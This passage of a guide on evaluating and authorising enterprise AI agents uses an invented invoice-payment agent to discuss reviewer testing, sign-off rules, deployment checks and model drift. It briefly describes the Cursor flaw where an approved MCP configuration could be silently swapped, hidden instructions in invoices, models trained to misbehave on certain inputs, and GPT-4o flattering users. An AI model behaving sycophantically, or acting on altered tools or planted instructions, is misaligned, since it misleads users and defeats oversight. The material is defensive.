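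Scale AI sells evaluation services, so it benefits if companies conclude that benchmark scores are not enough. However, the researchers did publish a result that went against their expectations. They had thought that reviewing every case in which the agent called the evidence unclear, whatever its confidence, would be wasteful, but on average this rule required slightly less review than a rule based on confidence alone (48.9% against 53.0%). The invoice company could likewise try simple rules, such as sending the clerk every invoice without an order number.

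READY's method is sound enough for a company to use, provided it measures its own reviewers.

### The invoice agent with a measured clerk

Suppose the company sends the clerk one invoice in five, chosen by amount and by the agent's confidence, and wants 95% of all invoices handled correctly. A wrongly rejected invoice counts as a failure. In testing, the agent gets 98% of the remaining invoices right, so *c* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.98. If the company assumes that the clerk resolves 90% of the routed invoices correctly, the result is

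*R* = 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.964

This meets the target. The company then runs a trial in which the clerk resolves 41 of 50 routed invoices correctly.

| Clerk's success rate | Basis | Invoices handled correctly | Failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Assumption | 96.4% | 72 |
| 82% | Trial result, 41 of 50 | 94.8% | 104 |
| 70.7% | Lower 95% bound from the trial | 92.5% | about 150 |

The trial result is slightly below the target, and its lower bound is well below it. Even that bound is optimistic, because it was calculated as if the agent's 98% were exact. If the 98% came from 392 correct invoices out of 400, its own lower bound would be about 96.4%, and combining the two lower bounds would give about 91%.

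To reach 95%, the clerk must resolve at least 83% of the routed invoices. If the agent's 98% were certain, a trial with 90 correct out of 100 would be just enough to show this, with a lower bound of about 83.6%.

The clerk's overall success rate can also hide careless approval. Suppose the agent's proposal was right on 35 of the 50 invoices and wrong on 15, and the clerk approved 34 of the right ones and corrected 7 of the wrong ones, for a total of 41 successes. A clerk who approved everything without looking would have scored 35 out of 50, or 70%, almost the same as the lower bound, so the trial can barely rule out that the clerk adds nothing. The evaluator should report separately that the clerk corrected 7 of 15 errors and overturned 1 of 35 correct proposals.

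Review improves the result only on invoices that the clerk is more likely than the agent to get right, so sending the clerk more invoices would not necessarily help. A clerk who is right 82% of the time would probably make the result worse on invoices that the agent gets right 98% of the time.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In an experiment with paid testers, the testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also published the result to support making its automated check the default.

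Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people may also pay more attention to one meaningful decision than to many small ones.

The automated check at first missed 12% of a set of attacks built to defeat it, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the check's miss rate in normal use, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

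Approval requests often leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that starts a script but not what the script would do. Some reports fall into both groups. A screen that shows the clerk only "Pay 4,512 euros to this supplier?" has the same defect. It should also show the purchase order and whether the supplier's bank account has changed.

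More information does not guarantee better decisions, however. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. When the agent had to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets, 10 of 12 supervised attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that three items were in the shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

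The researchers then designed a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster but were hardly more accurate. When people missed an error, those using the new screen were more confident that the agent was right than those using the old one. The samples are small, but the results give the invoice company a reason to judge a new approval screen by the errors clerks catch, and to give little weight to how fast or confident the clerks are.

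The number of approval requests is part of the safeguard's design. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks its reviewer to approve five actions a day with one that asks for five hundred. The second system's reviewer is more likely to approve a dangerous action, even though the system looks more cautious. These results come from a model of fatigue, not from tests with human reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that people who supervise an automated process gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. A clerk who no longer matches invoices by hand may catch fewer errors after a year than during the first trial.

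All this evidence applies imperfectly to the clerk, so the company needs its own measurement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight research it uses predates agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to autonomous actions.

### Measuring the clerk

Srivastava gives human review no credit until someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. His criteria are easy to apply to the clerk:

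- how many planted errors the clerk catches, and how many wrong proposals the clerk approves
- how many correct proposals the clerk rejects, since someone who blocks everything is no use either
- how long the clerk spends on each case, and how many cases arrive
- whether the clerk can act before the money leaves
- whether the clerk has the authority to block or reverse a payment

If the clerk has no such authority, the review fails whatever the other results.

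The clerks handle 400 routed invoices a week, or about 1,600 in four weeks. Over those four weeks, the evaluator could add 60 wrong proposals, three each working day at different times. The planted proposals should resemble real errors, such as a changed bank account, a duplicate or a missed discount. The payment server has to stop every planted payment, even if a clerk approves it. The clerks should know that the company tests them this way, but not when.

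If the reviewers catch 51 of the 60 planted errors, their catch rate is 85%, with a lower bound of about 75%. The evaluator can also compare the catch rate at the start of the day with the rate in the last hour, but with about 20 planted errors in each period, the comparison would reveal only a large drop. The test should include the month-end rush and the colleague who takes over in August, because the sign-off will cover both.

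The result may still be too favourable. If real errors are rarer than three a day, the planted ones can keep clerks more alert than they would normally be. The evaluator could plant fewer errors over a longer period, but that would delay the sign-off.

If the clerks miss too many errors, the company can send them fewer invoices, improve the screen, or have the server hold any payment to a recently changed account. Each of these changes the configuration, so the evaluator has to measure again how many errors the clerks miss.

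## Making the decision and writing the sign-off

After testing, the evaluator has results for the invoice agent, such as the number of wrong payments in a sample of invoices and the number of planted errors that the clerks caught. Before the company can switch the agent on, the evaluator has to judge what each result shows about its claim, and then someone with authority has to decide what the agent may do. R-BED, Srivastava's framework, has explicit rules for both steps.

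### From a result to a status

Srivastava separates the test result, the assessment and the decision into three records. The test result contains the counts, intervals and trajectories. The assessment gives each claim one of four statuses, with reasons. The decision records what the agent may do and who authorised it. The table applies the four statuses to the invoice agent, mostly using the claim that it makes wrong payments on fewer than 1% of invoices.

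| Status | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence is adequate for the stated version, population, period and conditions | 2 wrong payments in 773 invoices, so the rate is at most about 0.8% |
| Refuted | The evidence shows a violation | 20 wrong payments in 773, so the rate is at least about 1.7% |
| Unresolved | The evidence is too thin, too narrow or too dependent on the builder | 6 wrong payments in 773, so the rate could be as high as 1.5% |
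| Not applicable | Someone has written down a reason that others can check | A claim about memories from earlier invoices, because the harness deletes the memory after each one |

Six wrong payments in 773 is a rate of 0.78%, which is below the 1% threshold. The claim is unresolved, though, because a true rate above 1% is still plausible.

Separate records make disagreements easier to settle. If an auditor thinks the 773 invoices came from an unusually quiet month, the count stays the same but the status may change to unresolved. If the finance director wants a shorter trial, only the decision changes.

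### Five decisions and eight rules

Srivastava allows five decisions.

| Decision | Meaning | When the invoice company might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The agent may do the whole job within its stated limits | The evidence supports every important claim |
| Restrict | The agent may do part of the job, under explicit conditions | Payments are well tested but emails are not |
| Escalate | The decision needs someone with more authority | The possible loss exceeds what the finance director may accept |
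| Remediate | The builder must fix a fault, and someone independent must retest it | The agent pays twice when a reply gets lost |
| Stop | The company suspends or retires the agent | The live agent has leaked bank details |

*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports on a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by the communications company Sinch, which found that 74% of the enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deployment. The share was 81% among those with the most mature governance, perhaps because they notice problems sooner. In 16% of cases, the company withdrew the agent because it could not work out what had gone wrong.

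Eight rules limit when a company may choose Deploy or Restrict. Several of them are stricter where the possible harm is severe or irreversible.

1. The authorisation has a named authoriser, a date and an expiry date.
2. It states what would end it early and how the company would notice.
3. Deploy is not allowed if the evidence refutes an important claim, or if an absolute prohibition is refuted or unresolved. The company must set thresholds before testing.
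4. Deploy is not allowed while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.
5. Restrict must state the scope, the exposure limit, the duration and the population. If a claim about severe or irreversible harm is refuted or unresolved, the company must also name a tested safeguard outside the model that prevents that harm.
6. A safeguard counts only if there is evidence that it works, and limits on the agent's authority must be enforced outside the model.
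7. Where harm could be severe or irreversible, some evidence must come from outside the building and operating team, and the approver must be neither the evaluator nor the business owner. Security and privacy specialists must also have assessed any such risks in scope.
8. The remaining risk is an upper bound or "unknown", never zero. Insurance doesn't count as reducing harm.

Rule 5 prevents the common mistake of responding to a safety doubt only by limiting how much the agent does. If the company doubted whether the agent's emails were safe and let it send only 5% of them, there would be fewer leaks, but each one would still reach a stranger. In Srivastava's invented refund example, the agent handles 5% of support tickets for 30 days. This is acceptable under the rule because two server checks block excessive refunds and access to other customers' accounts.

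A company may make an exception to a rule if it records the reason, the approver and an expiry date. The exception does not change the status of any claim, so an unresolved claim stays unresolved even if a director accepts it.

Srivastava labels the four levels of independence behind rule 7 as I0 to I3.

| Level | Who produced the evidence | In the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The building or operating team | The developer who wrote the prompt |
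| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | A tester who reports to the same IT manager |
| I2 | An independent function with its own reporting line | Internal audit |
| I3 | An outside party with no commercial stake in the outcome | A laboratory that earns the same fee whatever it finds |

An independent evaluator is less likely to have a conflict of interest but can still run a poor test. For example, an outside auditor who tests an invoice-processing agent only on tidy invoices learns less about it than a developer who tests it on blurred ones.

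Nobody has tested R-BED empirically. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses that need studies. One is that trained reviewers would agree on the status of a claim more often than they would by chance. Another is that the rules would block decisions that experts consider unsupported without blocking many that experts would accept. Until someone runs those studies, the best reason to use the rules is that each one guards against a recognisable mistake. The rules could still prove too strict, or too slow to apply to every agent.

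### What a single score can hide

A simpler method is to combine all the results into one number. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate based on the share of test scenarios an agent passes. Approval is automatic at 95% or more. A person decides if the rate is between 80% and 95%, and a rate below 80% blocks the release.

An agent tried at a Vietnamese bank shows the weakness of this approach. It processed 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If those two misses had been the only failures in 40 cases, the pass rate would have been 95%, enough for automatic approval. A pass rate also doesn't measure whether the tests leave out necessary scenarios. In Tuan and Sanyal's pilot, the best method of generating scenarios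 covered an average of 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, although their certificate is supposed to require 95%.

Separate minimums avoid some of these problems. For high-risk uses, the scheme in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) requires a system to reach a threshold on each of five dimensions: risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. A good auditability score therefore can't make up for weak control.

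The ProofAgent Index, from July 2026, combines both ideas. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, scores an agent from 0 to 100 on four dimensions: its behaviour in tests (evaluation, *E*), the quality of its instructions, tools and background information (context, *Q*), compliance (*C*) and governance (*G*). With equal weights, the index is their geometric mean:

index = (*E* × *Q* × *C* × *G*)^(1/4)

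A geometric mean penalises one low score more than an ordinary average does. A hard block, such as a critical safety failure or missing mandatory evidence, also caps the index at 64. An agent needs at least 65 to count as "ready with caveats" and at least 85 to count as "ready".

### Checking the ProofAgent experiment

Bousetouane tested 12 configurations: three models, each with a basic or a fuller context, in finance and healthcare. Each configuration first went through 25 turns of adversarial tests, which produced the four scores. It then went through 10 turns with different traps, which determined whether it passed or failed.

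| Domain, model and context | *E* | *Q* | *C* | *G* | Index | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Llama 3 8B, basic | 2 | 28 | 55 | 50 | 19.81 | Fail |
| Healthcare, Llama 3 8B, basic | 3 | 30 | 56 | 51 | 22.52 | Fail |
| Finance, Llama 3.3 70B, basic | 50 | 38 | 68 | 61 | 52.98 | Fail |
| Healthcare, Llama 3.3 70B, basic | 51 | 40 | 69 | 62 | 54.35 | Fail |
| Finance, Llama 4 Maverick, basic | 51 | 42 | 70 | 63 | 55.44 | Fail |
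| Healthcare, Llama 4 Maverick, basic | 52 | 44 | 71 | 64 | 56.78 | Fail |
| Finance, Llama 3 8B, fuller | 48 | 78 | 82 | 78 | 69.95 | Fail |
| Healthcare, Llama 3 8B, fuller | 52.04 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 80.00 | Fail |
| Finance, Llama 3.3 70B, fuller | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80.00 | Pass |
| Healthcare, Llama 3.3 70B, fuller | 99 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 90.63 | Pass |
| Finance, Llama 4 Maverick, fuller | 99 | 87 | 90 | 88 | 90.88 | Pass |
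| Healthcare, Llama 4 Maverick, fuller | 99 | 89 | 91 | 90 | 92.17 | Pass |

The main result is an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.98. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failing configuration has a lower index than a randomly chosen passing one, with ties counting as half. A useless index has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The eight failures and four passes form 32 pairs. The failing configuration has the lower index in 31 of them, and the other pair ties at 80.00, so the AUC is 31.5/32, or 0.98.

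The table doesn't support Bousetouane's main conclusion from this result, that the full index predicts failure better than behaviour alone. He reports an AUC of 0.80 for the evaluation score, but it should be 1.0, because every failing configuration scored 52.04 or less on evaluation and every passing one scored at least 96. The full index rated three configurations "ready with caveats", and two of those failed.

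The tie also disappears without rounding. The failing configuration scores 80.002 and the passing one 79.997, so the AUC of the index is 31/32, or 0.97. An ordinary average of the four scores gives the same AUC, so the table shows no advantage for the geometric mean.

The experiment also does not test the cap. A hard block limited all six configurations with the basic context to a maximum score of 64, but none of them scored above 57 without the cap, so it changed no scores. Bousetouane nevertheless reports an AUC of 0.97 without the cap and 0.98 with it, which is impossible if the scores are the same.

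The pass or fail outcome measured only how the agents behaved in adversarial tests. The experiment did not measure what happens after something goes wrong, which is when a named owner or a rollback plan mainly matters, so these errors don't show that governance is unimportant.

In a larger test of the same models, covering 10,000 turns, 65.74% of turns had a defect with the basic context and 17.84% with the fuller one. The rate fell from 49.79% to 0.54% for Llama 3.3 70B, but the small Llama 3 8B still had defects in 52.13% of turns, down from 98.44%. This adds to the evidence that a configuration matters as much as its model. However, the fuller context changed the instructions, background information, tool descriptions and guardrails all at once, so the test doesn't separate their effects. The tests were adversarial, so the percentages don't predict failure rates in ordinary use.

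Bousetouane works for the company that makes the tool and declares this in the paper. Some of the design is still useful. The tool blocks a release when evidence is missing, but also reports the score before the cap, so developers can see whether a blocked agent is improving. The company with the invoice agent could use such a score to compare versions of the agent, but should base the release decision on the status of each claim.

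### Automated gates and human decisions

An automated gate runs a fixed set of tests and blocks a release if the results fall short. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes one that grew out of work with a large bank. To pass, an agent that analyses company reports needs at least 85% accuracy, 80% of its content supported by the sources, 90% correct tool use and full compliance, all in the same run.

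Speed is the main advantage. Preparing the evidence by hand had taken weeks, and the prompt or model had often changed before the approval arrived, so the approval applied to a version of the agent that no longer existed.

But the gate checks only what its designers thought of. Its compliance test looks for phrases such as "guaranteed returns", so a promise worded differently could pass. The gate also compares averages with the thresholds, so an agent that answered 128 of 150 questions correctly would pass at 85.3%, although its true accuracy could plausibly be about 80%. The designers could correct this by comparing a confidence bound with the threshold instead. De Jesus leaves independent validation, legal review and accountable sign-off to people.

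In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of companies with autonomous agents that allowed, or planned to allow, some production changes on automated results alone fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. According to Plumb, 32% already allowed it in August and 24% were working towards it. The share that expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%, though the two surveys had different respondents.

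They kept using automated tests, however, and the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. In an earlier survey, which Machine Learning Times reposted, only one respondent in 20 fully trusted automated evaluation, but two-thirds allowed releases based on it alone or were working towards doing so.

People can also make the wrong decision. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It released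 the update because of the favourable user results, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

In R-BED's terms, nobody had written a claim about sycophancy for a test to refute. The testers' unease was a reason to write one and treat it as unresolved. OpenAI later committed to explicitly approving model behaviour for each launch, and to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the measurements look good.

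The GPT-4o case can make testers' doubts look more reliable than they are, because companies rarely publish accounts of releases that went well despite them. If every vague worry blocked a release, few agents would be approved. A sensible compromise is to give the evaluator a few days to turn each worry into a claim and test it. If a tester says that the invoice agent "seems too eager to pay", the evaluator could check how often it pays invoices that lack a delivery note.

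Sign-off is useful only if the approver has information beyond what the gate checks and is free to refuse. The approver should therefore see the test results, the testers' doubts, and a list of what nobody tested. An approver shown only a page of passed checks would treat approval as a formality, as tired users of Claude Code did with its permission prompts.

The finance director is a good approver for the invoice agent because the director can accept a loss on the company's behalf, can order the agent stopped, and did not build or test it. The head of accounts payable signs as business owner and confirms that the job and the clerks' workload are described correctly. Internal audit signs for the evidence. For an agent that only drafts internal notes, a team leader's signature would probably be enough.

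People and automated gates can divide the work. Cuneo and colleagues allow a protective response to narrow or suspend an agent's activity, but require a new decision to expand it. The invoice company could likewise let its gate block the agent at any time, but allow only the finance director to give the agent more authority.

### The invoice agent's sign-off

Before the final tests, the company rewrites its "no violation" claims to cover what leaves its systems, whatever the model tries to do. Fixed rules on the servers can then provide much of the evidence. The company also no longer needs a separate claim about hostile text, because the new claims must hold even if an invoice contains hidden instructions. The agent and all the results below are invented.

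| Claim | Threshold | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the right supplier the right amount, once | Wrong payments on fewer than 1% of invoices | 2 wrong in 773; upper bound 0.8% | Supported |
| Money goes only to the account on record for the supplier named on the order | No violation | The server refused all 60 forced attempts, and internal audit checked the rule in the code | Supported |
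| No invoice gets more than 1,000 euros without a clerk's approval, even in several payments | No violation | The server refused all 60 forced attempts, and internal audit checked the rule in the code | Supported |
| When the supplier lookup is down, the agent does not pay, and tells the clerk | Fewer than 5% of outages mishandled | None mishandled in 60; upper bound 4.9% | Supported |
| The clerks catch wrong proposals | At least 70% of planted errors | 51 of 60 caught; lower bound 75% | Supported |
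| No email gives a supplier's bank details to anyone else | No violation | The filter stopped all 60 forced attempts, but every account number was in the usual format | Unresolved |

The payment and email claims differ because their data takes different forms. A payment has fixed fields, so the server can compare the account number with the supplier record, and an auditor can confirm the rule by reading a few lines of code. An email is free text, so the filter has to search it for account numbers. It might miss one that the agent writes in words or splits across two lines, and nobody tested those cases.

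The sign-off itself fits on one page, with the table of claims attached.

| Invoice agent sign-off | |
|---|---|
| Decision | **Restrict** |
| Configuration | Manifest c41a |
| Job | Match invoices to purchase orders and pay those up to 1,000 euros |
| Excluded | Sending emails. The mail server holds every message from the agent, and staff write to suppliers themselves |
| Environment and population | Live payment and records systems; invoices with an order number from suppliers already on record |
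| Exposure limit | 200 invoices and 60,000 euros a day, enforced by the payment server |
| Oversight | Two trained clerks decide on larger payments, with at most 80 approvals each per day |
| Evidence | Test records 2026-11; tests by internal audit (I2); separate security and privacy assessments |
| Unresolved claim | Emails might reveal a supplier's bank details |
| Safeguard for that claim | The mail server's hold, which stopped 60 of 60 forced messages, including some with account numbers in words |
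| Remaining risk | Up to 8 wrong payments a week, of at most 1,000 euros each; the rate at which the agent would leak bank details is unknown; delays for suppliers with unusual invoices are unknown |
| Testers' doubts | The agent's rejection messages sometimes include more detail than necessary |
| Monitoring | The head of accounts payable checks the payment and mail logs daily and sends a test message through the hold every week |
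| Ends early if | The model, prompt, harness, tools, permissions or safeguards change; an email leaves; a payment breaks a limit; or the hold fails a test |
| Valid | 7 December 2026 to 5 January 2027 |
| Approver | Maria Lind, finance director, 4 December 2026 |
| Business owner | Peter Aalto, head of accounts payable |
| Evaluator | Ines Moreau, internal audit |

Rules 3 and 4 both exclude Deploy. The ban on leaking bank details is absolute, whether the agent complies with it is still unresolved, and the company can't undo a leak. Restrict is possible because the hold prevents the harm whatever the agent writes. The hold works outside the model, and internal audit has tested it, as rule 5 requires.

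The other decisions fit less well. Remediate would keep the whole agent out of use while the builder improved the email filter, even though the evidence supports the payment claims. Escalate would be right if the finance director were not allowed to accept a possible loss of 60,000 euros in a day. Stop is unnecessary because the agent hasn't started work and the company can block the one dangerous action.

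A single pass rate would have led to a different decision. Pooling all 1,073 cases behind the six claims would give a rate of 99%, and Tuan and Sanyal's thresholds would approve the agent automatically. The untested email formats would not lower the rate, because it includes only cases that were run.

The company also has to ask whether the restricted agent is worth running. Cuneo and colleagues recommend comparing an agent with a credible alternative, such as ordinary software or people. Staff will still write the emails and handle half of the 2,000 weekly invoices. If the time saved on payments is worth less than the cost of the clerks, tests and monitoring, the company should keep its old process, even though the rules allow Restrict.

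The messages held during the 30 days can help the company resolve the email claim by showing what the agent tries to send, though a month without a leak would not prove that the next message is safe. The builder could replace free text with a template in which the agent chooses one of ten fixed rejection reasons and the mail server adds the invoice number and the supplier's address. Internal audit could then check the rule by reading the code, as it did for payments. The template would change the configuration, so the finance director would have to make a new decision before the agent could send its first email.

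## Checking that what runs is what was signed off

The finance director's sign-off on the invoice agent covers manifest c41a and ends early if the model, prompt, tools or permissions change. To enforce this, the company needs software that compares the agent with the manifest before release and again while the agent works, and that stops or limits the agent if the two differ.

### The release check

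A deployment can finish without errors and still put the wrong agent into service. *The deployment succeeded, but I deployed the wrong agent* (El Bruno, 2026), a developer's account, describes an agent that was active, reachable and free of errors. Its source code contained an instruction to introduce itself as a sample agent written in C#, but it answered that it was ChatGPT. The developer had deployed the wrong revision of the code. One question exposed this mistake, but if the invoice agent ran with its sixth prompt instead of its seventh, it might handle most invoices as usual, and the mistake might go unnoticed for weeks.

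A release check that would catch this has four steps.

1. The deployment system reads the configuration from the installed agent, not from the builder's files.
2. It hashes each component and then the whole manifest.
3. It looks for a sign-off with that hash that is valid for this environment and today's date.
4. It sends live invoices to the agent only if it finds one. Otherwise it refuses the release and lists the components that differ.

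Some entries have no hash. The system can compare the model's dated name letter by letter, but a person has to confirm that two trained clerks are on duty.

Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, guidance from October 2026, tells builders to set which version of an agent receives users' requests before they create a new candidate. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for hosting agents, a deployed version can't be changed, but requests go to the latest version by default, so a candidate meant for testing could start receiving live invoices at once. After creating the candidate, builders should note its exact version, test it, and promote that same version. A script that looks up "latest" again after the tests might promote something a colleague uploaded in the meantime.

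Microsoft treats each region as a separate release, with its own check of the version, model, tools and settings. Portal users, automated pipelines and security software can change settings, so an agent can differ from the tested one even if its code is identical. Microsoft bases this advice on its experience with several production systems, not on a controlled comparison.

### A tool that changed after approval

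A check at release doesn't cover later changes to a tool. Check Point Research's *CVE-2025-54136* describes this problem in the coding tool Cursor. When a user opened a project, Cursor prompted them once to approve the project's MCP configuration, the file that specifies which outside tools to start and how. After that approval, anyone who could edit the shared project could change what the configuration ran, and Cursor would run the new version without another prompt.

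Check Point reported the fault on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on 29 July. Any edit to the configuration, even an added space, now requires a new approval. This fixes the fault, but frequent requests to approve harmless edits could add to approval fatigue. Showing the user exactly what changed would help, and converting the file to a standard format before comparing it would avoid requests caused only by spacing.

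### A certificate tied to the agent's tools

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a way to repeat the comparison whenever an agent asks for access to a protected system. The agent carries a "capability-bound certificate", an extension of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The right-hand column shows how the invoice agent's certificate might look.

| Field | In the invoice agent |
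|---|---|
| Identity of the agent and of its issuer | The invoice agent; the finance department |
| Public key | The key that others use to check the agent's signatures |
| Model | Supplier, model name and version |
| Tools | Name, version, hash and permissions of each of the four tools |
| Limits | How sensitive the agent's credentials may be, how far it may delegate, which models it may use, and how many requests it may make |
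| Reproducibility | How closely a repeated run should match the original |
| Dates | 7 December 2026 to 5 January 2027 |
| Signature | The issuer's |

The software puts the tool list in a fixed order and format, so that the same list always produces the same bytes. It then hashes those bytes with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and the certificate contains the result. When the agent asks for a credential, such as the key to the payment server, a verifier goes through four steps.

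1. It checks that a chain of valid signatures leads back to a trusted issuer, and that no certificate in the chain grants more than the one above it.
2. It hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the certificate.
3. It checks that the credential is not more sensitive than the certificate allows.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

If any step fails, the verifier refuses access. For example, if the builder adds a tool for editing supplier bank details, the hash changes and the agent loses access to every protected system, including the payment server, until someone issues a new certificate. The four steps don't check the certificate's dates or the model's name. Ordinary certificate software usually checks dates, and Zhou's prototype caught an agent that ran Claude Haiku 4.5 under a certificate for Claude Sonnet 4. But the company should make sure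 its own verifier checks both.

Frequent checks add little delay. In Zhou's prototype, the checks and a signed log entry added about 0.6 milliseconds to a tool call that typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. For the invoice agent's 200 invoices, that would add less than a second a day. If the company checked the configuration only once a day, an agent with an altered prompt could make up to 60,000 euros of payments before the next check.

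The prototype detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged and raised no false alarm in 90 normal runs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.3%. Because Zhou designed both the attacks and the defences, the results show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how well it would resist an attacker who looks for a way around it.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate has no fields for the system prompt, the harness, the data sources or most safeguards. Zhou requires a new authorisation when an agent's capabilities change, but changes to its context, such as conversations, user instructions and memories, do not affect the hash. Someone could replace the invoice agent's seventh prompt with one that omits the supplier lookup, and the certificate would remain valid. The company could fix this by adding the manifest's hash as another signed field and having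 the verifier compare the whole manifest.

Zhou hashes a tool's source code when it is available. A closed tool is harder to cover because Zhou can hash only its public description (name, version and input format). As with the outside tax register in the manifest, this hash can't reveal a change in the tool's answers. Zhou acknowledges this limit and suggests comparing the tool's behaviour over time.

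Zhou also allows entries that cover a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool, so that small updates don't each need a new certificate. Without ranges, a company whose ten tools each change every week would need about 520 new certificates a year. But a range also lets in versions that no evaluator has tested, so it doesn't suit a sign-off for one exact configuration.

Like the log of changes, the current tool list has to come from a source the agent can't alter. A gateway between the agent and its tools could supply the list, because every call passes through it.

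### Hosted models

The company can hash its own prompt and code, but the supplier controls the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, while the model names stayed the same. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the model skip the most likely next token.

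The rate of misrouting also varied by cloud service. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A customer who switched services would have kept the same model but faced a different risk of misrouting.

Anthropic needed weeks to find the faults, even with full access to its servers. Its evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User reports also seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on production systems.

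A customer with a small test set could easily have missed the routing fault as well. If the company had sent 40 saved invoices, with one request each, while 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, the chance that at least one reached a wrong server would have been about 27%. In the worst hour, it would have been over 99%. Both figures assume that each request was routed independently, but Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so one customer might have seen no problems while another saw many.

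### Replay checks

A replay check runs recorded inputs again and compares the new outputs with the old ones. In Zhou's version, the verifier runs the model named in the certificate with the recorded input and settings. The certificate states whether the outputs must be identical or only similar. The check is inconclusive for agents whose outputs are not guaranteed to be either.

Identical requests can produce different text even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that other customers' requests in the same batch can slightly shift the model's calculations, and that successive requests may run on different hardware. A small shift can change one word, which may then change every later word.

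Zhou measured this variation at temperature zero in nine models from seven providers. The score is the share of character positions at which two answers match, so identical answers score 1.

| Model | Average match between repeated runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
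| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Answers from different models matched at 0.114 on average, so a replay of Haiku 4.5 is easy to tell from a replay of another model, but a replay of Kimi K2.5 is not. The score exaggerates small differences. "Paid 640 euros" and "I paid 640 euros" score 0, because the extra word moves every later character. Zhou also called the models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, so some of the variation in open models' answers may come from different hosts. The size of the study is unclear. Zhou reports 5,400 calls, but running 100 prompts ten times on each of nine models would require 9,000.

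At the best threshold Zhou found for this score, the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to about 43%. Zhou estimates that another model's answer passes at most 2% of the time. If that is right, about 41% of replays of an unchanged model would be flagged as substitutions. Zhou suggests raising an alarm if any of four similarity scores is too low, which would catch more substitutions but cause more false alarms.

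Zhou's guarantee uses the formula for clean test cases. Fifty replays without a mismatch give 99% confidence that the model now running would fail the comparison on less than 8.8% of similar requests. But an unchanged model that matches 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing all 50 replays.

Zhou also tested copies of three small open models that were given extra training to misbehave on certain inputs. Replays detected at least 90% of these copies in every setup. But the copies matched their originals at only 0.057, lower than the match between unrelated models in the other experiment, so they were probably easy to detect.

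For the invoice agent, comparing actions makes more sense than comparing text. Each week, the company can replay 40 saved invoices with the recorded tool responses, block the payments, and compare the payee and amount. It should choose invoices that the agent handled correctly in all of, say, 20 earlier runs, so that an error is unlikely to be chance. If a change made the agent fail on 5% of such invoices, the replay would have about an 87% chance of detecting it. If the agent failed on 1%, the chance would be only 33%.

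### Detecting a change from outside

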